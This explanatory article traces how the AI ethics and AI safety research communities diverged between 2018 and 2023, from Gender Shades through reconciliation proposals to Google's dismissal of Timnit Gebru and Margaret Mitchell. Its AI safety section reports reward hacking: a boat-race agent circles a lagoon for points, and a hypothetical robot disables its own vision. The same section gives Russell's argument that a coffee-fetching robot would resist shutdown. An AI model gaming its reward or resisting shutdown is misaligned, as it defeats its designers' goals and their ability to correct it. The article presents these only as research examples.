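# How the AI ethics and AI safety communities became opponents, 2018 to 2023

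## What each community studied and where it came from

AI ethics and AI safety are research communities that try to prevent artificial intelligence from doing harm. The AI ethics community does research and advocacy on fairness, accountability, labour and power in AI systems, and focuses mainly on present harms such as discrimination, exploitative data work, surveillance and false information. The AI safety community does research and advocacy on keeping advanced AI under control and preventing catastrophe, especially human extinction. The two communities came to treat each other as opponents between 2018 and 2023, although some of their members still met at the same conference at the start of that period.

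Extinction risk is the chance that advanced AI kills all humans. Writers on the subject often say "existential risk", which also covers permanent collapse or loss of humanity's future. They usually have in mind artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system able to do most or all of the intellectual work humans can do, which nobody had built in 2018. Much of the early argument about the danger came from the rationalists, the community around the website LessWrong. A large share of the funding for work on the risk came from effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and calculation to decide how to do the most good. Many effective altruists also hold that the very long-term future is a key moral priority, a view called longtermism.

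Both community names are contested. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2023), in *Views on AI aren't binary*, object that "ethics" is a misleading name for one side, since effective altruism is itself a position in moral philosophy. "Safety" is also misleading if it refers only to extinction, because a biased policing tool is a safety matter for the people it is used on. The University of York's *A tale of two research communities* (2020) points out that engineers who certify autopilots and other autonomous machines claim the word too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, found no agreement on what the field includes. They argue that it should include bias and privacy, which its members often treat as marginal. A long-time member of the field recalls in *"Alignment" and "Safety", part one* that people worried about extinction adopted "AI safety" around 2015 to gain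 legitimacy, stretching it to cover problems such as self-driving car crashes. Some of them later promoted "AI existential safety" because the older phrase had become too broad. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) uses the two community names "for the sake of convenience".

### Gender Shades and the institutions of AI ethics

By 2017 several companies sold software that guesses from a photograph whether a face is a man's or a woman's. In *Gender Shades*, Buolamwini and Gebru (2018) tested whether three of these products, from Microsoft, IBM and the Chinese company Face++, worked equally well for everyone. Joy Buolamwini was at the MIT Media Lab, and Timnit Gebru was at Microsoft Research.

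Lighter-skinned people made up 79.6 percent of IJB-A, a US government test set, and 86.2 percent of Adience, another common test set. Darker-skinned women were only 4.4 percent of IJB-A, so a product could fail on every one of them and still score above 95 percent. Buolamwini and Gebru therefore collected official portraits of 1,270 members of parliament from Rwanda, Senegal, South Africa, Iceland, Finland and Sweden. These countries rank high for the share of women in parliament, and their populations lie towards opposite ends of the range of skin colour. A dermatologist settled each face's grade on the six-point Fitzpatrick scale, a standard medical classification of skin. The first three grades counted as lighter and the last three as darker.

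The products made these errors, in percent, in April and May 2017:

| Product | All faces | Darker-skinned women | Darker-skinned men | Lighter-skinned women | Lighter-skinned men |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 6.3 | 20.8 | 6.0 | 1.7 | 0.0 |
| Face++ | 10.0 | 34.5 | 0.7 | 6.0 | 0.8 |
| IBM | 12.1 | 34.7 | 12.0 | 7.1 | 0.3 |

A buyer who saw only the first column would have thought all three products were usable. Darker-skinned women accounted for about a fifth of the faces but more than 60 percent of each product's mistakes.

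The gap remained when Buolamwini and Gebru looked at South Africa alone, where the portraits matched the European ones in resolution and showed both lighter and darker faces. They checked this because the portraits from African parliaments tended to have lower resolution and more varied poses, which might have explained the gap. Every error that Microsoft's product made on the South African portraits was on a darker-skinned woman.

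The cause is less certain than the disparity. Buolamwini and Gebru wrote that darker skin might correlate with facial shapes or styles of presentation that were rare in the companies' training data. *Understanding Unequal Gender Classification Accuracy from Face Images* (2018) investigated the question and found that skin type has a minimal effect by itself, according to *Does Face Recognition Error Echo Gender Classification Error?* (2021). That finding matters for repairing the software, but it doesn't change how often the software misclassified women. The audit was also limited to two gender labels and to guessing gender, which is a different task from recognising a person. Buolamwini and Gebru were worried about police use of face recognition, which by one estimate they cited already covered at least 117 million Americans, and they said that other kinds of face software still needed testing.

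Buolamwini and Gebru's study also called for accountability, which they defined as reporting results for each group of people and working to close the gaps. They published it at the first Conference on Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency, held at New York University's law school on 23 and 24 February 2018. The organisers expected more than 450 people from computer science, statistics, social science and law (ACM FAccT, 2018). The conference grew out of a workshop for machine-learning researchers that had run for over four years, and its funders included the MacArthur Foundation, Google and Facebook's research arm. It was first called FAT* and took its present name, FAccT, in 2020.

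The community had two other new organisations by then. Kate Crawford, a researcher at Microsoft, and Meredith Whittaker, who led a research group at Google, opened the AI Now Institute at New York University in November 2017. According to NYU Tandon's *New Artificial Intelligence Research Institute Launches*, it was the first AI research institute founded and led by women. Its partner was the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), and the head of the NAACP Legal Defense Fund, a civil-rights law organisation, sat on its advisory board. The second organisation, Black in AI, traces its origin to 2016, when Gebru counted six Black people, herself included, among the 5,500 attendees at the field's largest academic conference. She and the computer scientist Rediet Abebe founded it the next year to help Black researchers attend such meetings.

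### The boat race and the institutions of AI safety

Reinforcement learning trains a program, by trial and error, to collect more of a numerical reward. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes a program the laboratory trained this way to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game gives points for hitting targets along the course and none for progress towards the finish. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect finishing the race. The program instead found an isolated lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets, timing each pass to catch them as they reappeared. Although the boat caught fire, hit other boats and went the wrong way, it scored on average 20 percent more than human players.

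DeepMind (2020) explained that the points for targets had changed which strategy was best, and the program learned that strategy. The program worked, but people had made a mistake in specifying its goal.

AI safety researchers turned failures of this sort into a research agenda. Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, who worked at Google, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, defined an accident as unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design. They set out five problems, using an imaginary office-cleaning robot:

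- Negative side effects: the robot knocks over a vase because it can clean faster that way.
- Reward hacking: the robot earns its reward for seeing no mess by switching off its own vision. The boat belongs here.
- Scalable oversight: the robot should treat a stray phone differently from a sweet wrapper, but nobody has time to check each decision.
- Safe exploration: the robot may experiment with mopping, but must never try a wet mop on an electrical outlet.
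- Distributional shift: habits that it learned in an office turn dangerous on a factory floor.

The argument that connects the vase to human extinction is older than this paper, and its best-known statement is *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In Harding and Kirk-Giannini's summary, AI systems will pursue longer-term goals with less supervision as they become more capable. Those goals will probably conflict with human flourishing, because designers specify goals badly, and systems with very different goals will still converge on gathering resources. The University of York post repeats a short version by the computer scientist Stuart Russell: "You can't fetch the coffee if you're dead." A robot whose only goal is to deliver coffee has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off.

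The boat race is good evidence that designers misstate goals, but it is no evidence about whether a future system would make long plans or could overpower the people trying to correct it. In 2016 the case for those premises was mostly reasoning about machines that did not exist. Amodei and colleagues were wary of such reasoning. They wrote that talk of extreme scenarios can become needlessly speculative, and they listed the institutes that studied superintelligence under "Futurist Community".

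They still had ties to that community. One of them, Paul Christiano, worked partly on a grant from the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that did much to bring extinction risk to the attention of established AI researchers. In January 2015 the institute gathered academics, company researchers and experts in economics, law and ethics in Puerto Rico. It kept the press out so that people could speak candidly, according to its *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015). An open letter followed, calling for research on "robust and beneficial" AI. CSER, a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, lists Russell, the physicist Stephen Hawking and DeepMind's three founders among the signatories in its *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015). Bostrom also signed, as did Eliezer Yudkowsky, the rationalist who began writing about the danger in the 2000s.

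Days later Elon Musk gave the Future of Life Institute $10 million for research grants. CSER (2015) reported that most of it would pay for technical work and the rest for economics, law, ethics and policy. That December Musk also co-founded OpenAI, whose stated purpose was to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. A second meeting, at Asilomar in California in January 2017, produced 23 principles for AI. One is that the prosperity AI creates should be shared broadly, and another, listed under longer-term issues, deals with catastrophic risks.

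Effective altruism gave this network much of its social life. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises an ethnography of the field by Ahmed and colleagues (2024), who observed its online forums, forecasting sites and prize competitions. They found a close-knit group that had its own jargon and relied heavily on trust and reputation. They thought these habits gave a small community unusual influence over policy and put it at risk of groupthink.

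### How the two differed

Bristow and colleagues trace one source of the disagreement to different estimates of a probability. People in AI safety generally think that, if the technology keeps developing, someone will eventually be able to build autonomous agents that nobody can control. People in AI ethics generally think this is negligibly likely, or impossible, for the foreseeable future. Someone who puts the chance at ten percent will therefore find it strange to spend a career on face software, while someone who puts it near zero will question the first person's motives.

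The two communities also differed in training and method. AI ethics grew out of work on algorithmic bias, critical theory, and science and technology studies, which examines how societies shape technology. Its researchers could point to products already on sale and the people those products had failed. AI safety drew on control theory, computer science and analytic philosophy, and its researchers had to argue from simplified examples to future systems. Each community's evidence looks weak by the other's standard, because an audit cannot show what will happen in twenty years and a thought experiment does not document harm to real people.

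Their values also differed, though less neatly. Bristow and colleagues describe the safety agenda as mainly utilitarian, aimed at benefiting the greatest number of people, including future generations. The ethics agenda gives priority to those who carry the heaviest burdens now. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) describes the contrast as one between control and justice. Each community sought political allies who fit its values. AI Now sought allies among civil-rights lawyers, who saw the companies as part of the problem. The organisers at Puerto Rico sought them among the heads of laboratories, who mattered because they might one day build the dangerous system.

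The two communities also seem to have differed in who belonged to them. Women founded AI Now, and Black researchers founded Black in AI because there had been so few of them elsewhere. Critics of AI safety described its members as highly educated white men from a handful of elite institutions. CSER's announcement of the 2015 letter partly fits that description, since thirteen of the fourteen signatories it names at the start are men. These examples don't establish the overall makeup of either field.

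### Common ground and early friction

The programme of another new conference, on AI, Ethics, and Society (AIES), is the clearest sign that the two communities were not yet enemies. AIES met in New Orleans three weeks before FAT*. *The First AAAI/ACM Conference on AI, Ethics, and Society Program Guide* (2018) lists the Future of Life Institute and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative among the sponsors. The conference opened with a public panel on superhuman intelligence. The first full morning included an hour on value alignment, the problem of giving machines the right goals, with a talk on whether an AI system would accept human correction. An hour on bias and fairness followed immediately, with the same chair. In the afternoon a speaker from the ACLU discussed civil rights. Russell sat on the programme committee, and Abebe presented a student poster. *1st AAAI/ACM Conference on Artificial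 Intelligence, Ethics, and Society* (2018), a retrospective, records a sold-out meeting with over 300 registrations.

The two communities had other connections. Amodei and colleagues wrote that they strongly supported work on fairness and privacy, and expected it to overlap usefully with their own. AI Now included safety among its themes. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google signed the 2015 letter and later co-wrote a critique of software meant to infer character from faces. *Gender Shades* cites that critique. The Future of Life Institute also funded The Hastings Center's *Control and Responsible Innovation*, a project in which Russell wrote on provably beneficial AI and the philosopher Shannon Vallor on machine ethics. One part of the project's report is titled "Silo-busting, Collaboration, and Trust", so someone had already noticed that groups were working in isolation.

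The first public attack came before any of these conferences. In June 2016, the same month *Concrete Problems* appeared, Crawford published *Artificial Intelligence's White Guy Problem* in the New York Times. She began with Musk and Bostrom, whose warnings had attracted millions of dollars, and called such worries "a distraction from the very real problems with artificial intelligence today". One of her examples was software that scores criminal defendants. The news organisation ProPublica had found that it was twice as likely to wrongly flag black defendants as future offenders as it was white defendants. Crawford ended by writing that the loudest voices on superintelligence were "affluent white men", and that perhaps for them the biggest threat was an artificial "apex predator", but that for people who already faced bias, the threats had arrived.

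This is the distraction claim, which holds that attention, money or political effort spent on extinction risk is taken from present harms. Crawford tied it to a second charge, about the social position of the people who worried about extinction. Both charges could be true and extinction could still be likely, because its likelihood does not depend on who warns of it. Her complaint fitted Musk and Bostrom better than Amodei and colleagues, who wanted to study the faults of working systems and had made much the same complaint about speculation. But the superintelligence debate got the headlines, and it was fair to ask why defendants with wrong risk scores did not get them.

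Crawford made the case again in October 2016, this time to scientists and with the legal scholar Ryan Calo. The White House had just published a report on the future of AI. In *There is a blind spot in AI research*, published in *Nature*, Crawford and Calo (2016) argued that fears about the future were distracting researchers from the risks of systems already in use. The article appeared more than a year before AIES brought the two subjects together.

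## Early proposals to join near-term and long-term concerns

Between 2018 and 2021, several researchers argued that the two communities could settle their differences. They usually described the split as "near-term" versus "long-term" concerns. Near-term concerns were problems with AI systems already in use or soon to be, such as biased software. Long-term concerns were the effects of much more advanced systems, including extinction.

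Crawford's article in the New York Times prompted the earliest proposal. Seth Baum (2016), of the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute, quoted her charge that long-term concerns were a distraction in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that October. He made a full proposal in *Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Baum called those focused on near-term AI presentists and those focused on long-term AI futurists. He counted most AI researchers as presentists, not only those who studied discrimination. One was Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars.

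Baum thought the division between "intellectualists," who develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists," who develop it for its effects on society, mattered more. Crawford and Bostrom would both be societalists, and Baum named three things societalists could do together. They could make it normal for AI researchers to care about the effects of their work. They could do technical research that helps with both present and future systems, such as *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, which Dario Amodei said both factions had praised. They could also press for policies and institutions that would outlast today's technology.

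He also noticed an irony in the principle that all lives count equally. It is a reason to oppose racial bias in the courts, but if it extends to people not yet born, it is also a reason to rank that bias below anything that threatens humanity's whole future.

Baum advised starting with near-term issues partly because they would attract more researchers, some of whom might then come to care about the long term. He called this a win for both sides, but it was a weakness in the plan because someone who had spent a career on discrimination could take it for a recruitment strategy.

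In the two-page *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI* (2019), Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh proposed a simpler exchange. They argued that people worried about the distant future should attend to the present, because research directions, policies and collaborations formed now could shape what comes later. People working on immediate problems could use the other side's forecasting and contingency planning. The benefits look uneven. Cooperating would serve the first group's main goal, but the planning methods offered to the second would probably do little for people already harmed by AI, such as a defendant given a wrong risk score.

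### What "near-term" hides

Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, objected to the labels "near-term" and "long-term." They found that writers used the labels for four separate questions, each with a range of answers rather than two. As a test of the labels, suppose a hospital buys software that ranks emergency patients by urgency, and the software ranks people with sparse medical records too low. Many of them have sparse records because they could seldom afford a doctor.

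| Dimension | Question | The triage software |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities | How advanced is the AI? | It is an ordinary product, already on sale. |
| Impacts | How far ahead do the effects reach? | A patient waits too long tonight. In ten years the next version has learned from this one's rankings, and few nurses can rank patients unaided. |
| Certainty | How well do people understand the effects? | An auditor can measure waiting times now. The nurses' loss of skill is a guess. |
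| Extremity | How large is the harm? | A few patients die in one hospital, or many die across a country whose hospitals all bought the product. |

"Near-term" fits the first row but only part of the others. The label obscures the slow effects, which both communities could easily miss. A bias audit might cover only tonight's waiting times, and an AGI researcher might consider the software too simple to study. Yet the nurse who can no longer overrule the ranking is a small example of people losing control of a machine. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought that researchers had neglected the lasting effects of fairly simple systems, and they focused most of their own work on these effects.

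The labels also led people to misunderstand what they disagreed about. The AI researcher Oren Etzioni answered Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon. Stuart Russell and the political scientist Allan Dafoe replied that Bostrom's argument did not depend on superhuman AI being close. Prunkl and Whittlestone thought the two sides actually disagreed about whether anyone could do useful work on the problem yet, and how much that work mattered.

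They suggested that certainty and extremity have more to do with people's motives than with time. Someone who wants to prevent the worst outcomes usually has to accept speculation, while someone who insists on solid evidence will usually work on smaller harms. They thought this tension might be a central cause of the divide. They also mentioned a motive that their four dimensions leave out, the belief in helping the worst-off first. A person who holds this belief will probably work on social justice, whatever they think about certainty or scale.

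### The safety agenda and real accidents

In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety, Revisited*, Raji and Dobbe (2024), two researchers at the AI Now Institute, approached the problem from an AI ethics perspective. They compared three of the five problems in Amodei and colleagues' list with failures of real products. The workshop paper went online only in 2024, but it cites nothing later than 2020.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed a woman in Tempe, Arizona, while its operator was looking at a phone. Uber's managers could review how operators behaved on their drives but rarely did, and US accident investigators blamed the company's "inadequate safety culture". So although the crash looks like unsafe exploration by a learning system with nobody supervising it, Uber did have a form of supervision. In a fatal Tesla crash in Florida in 2016, the driver could have overridden Autopilot but had come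 to rely on it too much to react. In both cases, people failed to use a safety feature that a designer would ask for.

Their medical example was a tool for advising on cancer treatment, which IBM built from its Watson system for the M. D. Anderson Cancer Center in Houston. The hospital invested $62 million over five years. Privacy law kept Watson from using patients' records, so it relied on official guidelines and journal articles. Then a trial of a new drug changed how doctors treated lung cancer, but only four of its 55 patients had that disease, too few to change Watson's recommendations. The hospital ended the programme before any doctor trusted the tool enough to use it on patients.

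In the Netflix case, subscribers sued the company for exposing private records in a contest to improve its recommendations. Raji and Dobbe doubted that Netflix would have backed down without the legal threat. Amodei and colleagues' list covers only unintended harm, so it excludes cases where a company knowingly sacrifices its customers' privacy to improve accuracy. Raji and Dobbe objected to this limit because it assumes that designers mean well. They wanted the people affected to have a say in safety requirements, rather than have "a small group of developers and entrepreneurs" set them alone.

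Raji and Dobbe made a serious attempt to use the safety community's ideas, and the car crashes support their argument well. But their approach would have excluded that community's main worry, because they asked researchers to derive safety problems from real cases, and no machine has escaped human control for good. Their rule guards against idle speculation, but researchers who followed it would have no earlier case to warn them of a disaster that can happen only once.

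### Agreement without shared reasons

Stix and Maas (2021), in *Bridging the Gap*, borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorized agreement" from constitutional law instead of trying to settle the argument. People reach such an agreement when they agree on what to do and leave aside why. It suits urgent practical problems where the underlying dispute will not end soon. Stix and Maas gave the example of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, which countries with very different philosophies adopted.

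They proposed four subjects for such agreements:

- Norms for publishing research that others could misuse. One side might fear new tools for criminals, and the other the open release of far more powerful systems.
- Limits on military AI, on which activists, lawyers and the Future of Life Institute already worked together.
- Protection of public debate from AI-made disinformation.
- Protection of citizens from hidden manipulation. Critics of surveillance want this now, and some longtermists fear that a future regime could fix its values in place for ever.

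Stix and Maas used the history of other technologies to argue that the two communities should cooperate soon. In 2003, a public quarrel between the nanotechnologists Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley reduced their field to a caricature. Scientists who opposed anti-missile systems in the 1950s and 1960s agreed on concrete goals, won over officials, and helped bring about the 1972 treaty limiting such systems. The third case was the 1975 Asilomar conference on genetic engineering. Stix and Maas feared that policymakers would start to treat a divided AI community as a set of interest groups. However, three cases chosen to support an argument cannot show that unity caused the successes.

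They acknowledged the drawbacks. An agreement of this kind may break when circumstances change, because nobody has worked out its limits. It may cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. Worst, the parties may agree only on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which commits them to nothing. The method also assumes that AI policy is urgent.

### Why the proposals did not hold

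Apart from Raji and Dobbe, most of the authors worked at institutes founded to study extreme risks or the long-term future, as Baum did. Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh was executive director of the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), where Matthijs Maas also worked. Carina Prunkl was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, and Jess Whittlestone was at Cambridge's Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence, which had a broader scope. Stix and Maas thanked Baum, Prunkl and Whittlestone for comments on their draft. The discussion of how to make peace with others took place largely within a small group of people who took extinction risk seriously.

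Some people in AI ethics took notice of these proposals. The Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised Prunkl and Whittlestone's argument in *The State of AI Ethics Report (June 2020)*, which called the divide "artificial". *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) gave similar space to Stix and Maas. This coverage was friendly but did not amount to a partnership, and direct replies from the community's best-known scholars are hard to find. Raji and Dobbe, who came closest to making a counter-proposal, cited neither Baum nor Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh.

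The proposals also addressed a different issue from the one their critics had raised. Crawford had complained about who decided which dangers counted, but Baum treated this mostly as a dispute about when the dangers would arrive. He rewrote the opening of her article to show how a reconciled version might read. His version kept inequality at work and in the courts, but dropped her sentence about sexism and racism and her mentions of Musk and Bostrom, whom she had criticized. It replaced the "prominent voices" who had warned of extinction with people who celebrate AI as an intellectual triumph, and added extinction to the list of serious concerns.

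Prunkl and Whittlestone's scheme is fairer, but it has a similar gap. A researcher could place the triage software on all four dimensions without asking who chose to buy it or whether a patient could challenge the ranking. Prunkl and Whittlestone classed AI Now's research as clearly about current systems and immediate effects, although a struggle over who controls an industry may last for generations. Stix and Maas came closer, since they wanted research on how companies capture their regulators. The alliance they proposed still required each side to see the other as a possible ally, and they published the proposal weeks after Google had dismissed Timnit Gebru.

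The proposals still offered good reasons for cooperation to people who already wanted it. The military campaign showed that people could cooperate without agreeing about AGI, and the triage example shows that the near-term and long-term labels hid common problems.

### Later attempts

By 2023 the dispute had become far more bitter. In *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*, Sætra and Danaher (2023) tried to calm it by applying the methods companies use to manage risk. They charted risks by likelihood and impact, placing human extinction from runaway AI at low likelihood and very high impact, and discrimination at extremely high likelihood and lower impact. They pointed out that a chemical company plans for both a spill tomorrow and the eventual end of its business model, and nobody sees either plan as dismissing the other. An organisation can also acknowledge a risk and decide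 to tolerate it for now.

Sætra and Danaher said their placings of risks on the chart were only illustrative, but the placings are what the two communities disagree about. They also conceded that some critics regard even the choice of which risks to chart as a political act. The linguist Emily Bender had said that people who warn of extinction were powerful latecomers who ignored earlier work, and so were "not natural allies" of those concerned with present harms. Sætra and Danaher doubted that anyone with this view would fill in a chart. They thought a limited truce on matters such as audits and military AI was possible, though perhaps unlikely.

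The most substantial attempt so far is the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI, which originated after the British government's AI safety summit of November 2023. According to the CDAC Network, a humanitarian group that has joined the association, a steering committee under Russell began work in May 2024, and the association became a registered non-profit that November. It held its first conference in Paris in February 2025. OECD's *Artificial intelligence update and media planner* (2025) lists among the speakers Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of modern AI who warns that it could cause human extinction, and Maria Ressa, a journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. Forrester's *Lessons From The Inaugural Conference* records that Margaret Mitchell, who had led Google's Ethical AI team with Gebru, also spoke. The meeting ended with a ten-point call to action, according to Center for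 AI Policy's *IASEAI '25* (2025).

The association has since grown to more than 2,000 members. Mitchell and Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British body that studies the social effects of data and AI, both sit on its council's community committee. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI has become an affiliate. Participation is wider than any of the earlier papers achieved, and it includes people whom AI ethics researchers would recognise as members of their own field. Much of the money, however, comes from the AI safety side. The Future of Life Institute recommended grants of $1.85 million in February 2025 and $1.95 million in July 2026.

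Other groups have come closer to Stix and Maas's idea without creating new institutions. AlgorithmWatch's *Engaging with Long term AI Risk Narratives* (2025) accepts that long-term risks are serious but rejects AGI as the sole focus, because highly capable models already need governing. The Future of Life Institute and Pause AI, which campaigns to halt the development of the most powerful systems, endorsed *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), as did the American Federation of Teachers, the actors' union SAG-AFTRA and the Congress of Christian Leaders.

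## Google's dismissal of Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell

Timnit Gebru joined Google in September 2018 to run its Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, who had founded it. Google ended Gebru's employment on 2 December 2020, after a dispute over a research paper, and fired Mitchell on 19 February 2021. The AI safety community had no part in the dispute, but the dispute bore on how far anyone could rely on the companies that build AI to limit its harms, a question the two communities had answered differently from the start.

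Before the dispute, the team seemed to show that a company could listen to its critics. It had about a dozen members, including social scientists. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) describes how one of them got Gmail to stop suggesting "he" in replies to messages that mentioned an engineer. The team also helped persuade Google to limit its face recognition service to public figures and sell it only to vetted media companies. Google gave up revenue by doing this, since Microsoft and Amazon were selling their services for almost any purpose.

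### The order to withdraw the paper

In September 2020 Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written anything about the ethics of language models, which are trained on large amounts of text to predict the next word. Bender had not, and they decided to write a paper together. Bender brought in a graduate student, and Gebru brought in Mitchell and three others from her team. They reviewed the known risks of very large language models and reported no new experiments. Google had a commercial interest in the subject because its search engine used its own language model, BERT.

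Many people at Google knew about the paper. Gebru told the public relations and policy staff before she began writing. In October she told Jeff Dean, Google's head of research, who replied that he "would definitely learn from reading it". She and her co-authors sent the draft to more than 30 researchers. According to slides by Bender (2022), it cleared Google's approval process before they submitted it to FAccT, the conference that had published *Gender Shades*.

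At about two in the afternoon on Thursday 19 November, Gebru received a calendar invitation to a meeting at 4.30. At the meeting Megan Kacholia, a vice-president senior to Gebru's manager, told her to retract the paper or remove the names of its Google authors by 27 November, the day after Thanksgiving. Gebru began to cry. In NPR's *Google Researcher Discusses Departure* (2020), she said her distress "wasn't really about the paper", since journals and conferences had rejected her work many times. She said she was upset because she had had to fight for everything at Google.

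Kacholia then gave Gebru's manager, Samy Bengio, a document listing objections to the paper and told him to read it to Gebru but not to send it. He read it to her on Thanksgiving Day. According to Gebru's memory and notes, the document said that the paper handled some topics "casually" and was too gloomy about the technology. It also said that Google had designed its own uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described. It proposed no specific edits. Gebru spent the holiday writing a six-page reply asking how she could revise the paper, and sent it to Kacholia on Friday. On Monday 30 November, Kacholia replied by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

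On Tuesday 1 December Gebru sent two emails. In the first, she told Kacholia she would take her own name off the paper if Google told her who had reviewed it and how, and if it set up a more open review process for future research. Otherwise she would leave once she had prepared her team.

The second email went to a mailing list for women in Google Brain, the company's main AI laboratory. Platformer published it in full in *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google*. Gebru told her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, because nobody held the company's leaders to account for ignoring them. She described the order to retract the paper, accused Google of "silencing marginalized voices", and suggested looking for ways to pressure the company from outside.

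The next evening, Wednesday 2 December, Gebru was on a road trip when a member of her team messaged to ask whether she had resigned. She then found an email from Kacholia in her personal account. Kacholia wrote that Google could not agree to her conditions and that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". She added that parts of Gebru's message to the mailing list were "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager". Gebru announced on Twitter that Google had fired her.

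### A resignation or a firing

Dean gave Google's account to the research staff on Thursday morning, in an email that Platformer also published. He wrote that the authors had shared the paper one day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks for review, and had submitted it without waiting for the reviewers. A team from several departments then found that the paper "didn't meet our bar for publication". Dean said it discussed the environmental cost of large models without mentioning later work that had made them more efficient, and bias without mentioning recent methods for reducing it. He wrote that Gebru had said she would leave unless she was given the name of everyone he and Kacholia had consulted, and that Google accepted "her decision to resign".

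Gebru says she never resigned. She told NPR that Google had "resignated" her, a word her team invented.

The two accounts agree on several facts. Someone at Google approved the paper, as Dean's email acknowledges, and Google ordered the authors to withdraw it only after they had submitted it. Gebru made staying conditional on changes, which Google refused, and Google chose the date on which she left. Vice reported that under California law, a worker who resigns with a planned leaving date has been fired if the employer ends the job at once. The rule does not fit Gebru's case perfectly, because she had offered to work out a date but had not named one. But Kacholia cited Gebru's email to colleagues as a separate reason for ending the job immediately, which an employer merely accepting a resignation does not need, so "dismissal" is the fairer word.

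Dean's criticism of the paper is weaker than his complaint about the deadline. The draft had 128 references. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* found that the draft did mention several efforts to make models smaller and to measure their bias, and argued that these were not enough. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, wrote that the company had always checked his submissions for sensitive material and "never for the quality of the literature review". Authors usually deal with missing references by adding them. FAccT's reviewers later accepted the paper.

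Google's reasons are still uncertain. Simonite could not establish who had decided to stop the paper. One employee who knew the review process told him that resistance grew as research came closer to search and advertising, the most powerful businesses in the company. Others suspected that rival teams working on responsible AI thought Gebru was intruding on their territory. Google said managers had been guarded about their objections because they feared she would circulate them. Some colleagues found her too confrontational. Gebru's best guess was that managers had been looking for a reason to get rid of her, largely because she spoke up.

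All of these could have contributed, but a later incident suggests that the paper's subject mattered as well as its author. After Gebru's departure, the Google researcher Nicholas Carlini complained in an internal email that company lawyers had played down the problems reported in another paper about language models and removed references to Google's own technology.

### The petition and Mitchell's dismissal

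Gebru's supporters started a petition that called her treatment "unprecedented research censorship" and an act of retaliation. Within days, more than 1,400 Google employees and 1,900 other people had signed it. MIT Technology Review reported that over 2,600 employees and 4,300 others had signed by 15 December. The following month, Fortune (2021) gave a lower total of close to 6,000, of whom 2,700 worked at Google. Gebru's former team also wrote to Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, to demand an apology and her reinstatement.

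Mitchell believed that racism and sexism at Google had caused Gebru's dismissal. To find evidence, she wrote a program that searched her work email for notes she had made about incidents of discrimination. In January 2021 Google's security system detected the search, and the company suspended her. Her union, the Alphabet Workers Union, said it was concerned that Google was retaliating against her for supporting Gebru.

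Google fired Mitchell on 19 February. The company said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by removing confidential business documents and other employees' private data (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*). Her lawyers said Google had fired her after she raised concerns about race and gender equity. The two explanations are compatible, since she ran the program to document how Google had treated Gebru. Outsiders could not judge how sensitive the documents were, because only Google knew exactly what she had taken.

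On the same day, Dean told staff that Google should have handled Gebru's departure "with more sensitivity". The company also began to count progress on diversity in its executives' performance reviews. Days earlier, it had put its responsible AI teams under one executive, Marian Croak, who had asked Gebru for a copy of the paper the previous autumn. In a video reported by Fortune (2021), Croak described a field full of conflict, asked "Whose definition of fairness, or safety, are we going to use?" and said she wanted a more diplomatic conversation. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) mentions that "a prominent researcher left Google" and lists changes that followed, including a more consistent research review and specialist staff to examine sensitive departures.

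These measures did not repair Google's relations with the AI ethics community. Bengio left for Apple after 14 years at Google. FAccT's organisers removed Google from the conference's list of sponsors. Luke Stark, a University of Western Ontario researcher who studies how AI affects society, told Simonite that he had turned down a $60,000 grant from Google. He had applied for it in December, when he still saw Gebru and Mitchell's team as a strong example of what researchers inside a company could do.

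As a result of Google's original order, the published version of *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, by Bender, Gebru and colleagues, lists four authors and no Google affiliation. Gebru appears under Black in AI. The fourth author is "Shmargaret Shmitchell" of "The Aether". The affiliation is probably a joke about the anonymous reviewers, since Gebru had titled her six-page reply "Addressing Feedback from the Ether at Google".

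### An institute outside the companies

On 2 December 2021, exactly a year after her dismissal, Gebru launched the Distributed AI Research Institute (DAIR) to do research free from the influence of large technology companies and to let researchers around the world set their own agenda in their own communities. SiliconANGLE (2021) reported that it started with $3.7 million from the Ford, MacArthur, Rockefeller and Open Society foundations and the Kapor Center. Rockefeller's share was small, nearly $200,000 according to the Rockefeller Foundation's *Grants to Black in AI and DAIR* (2022), which also lists $300,000 for Black in AI.

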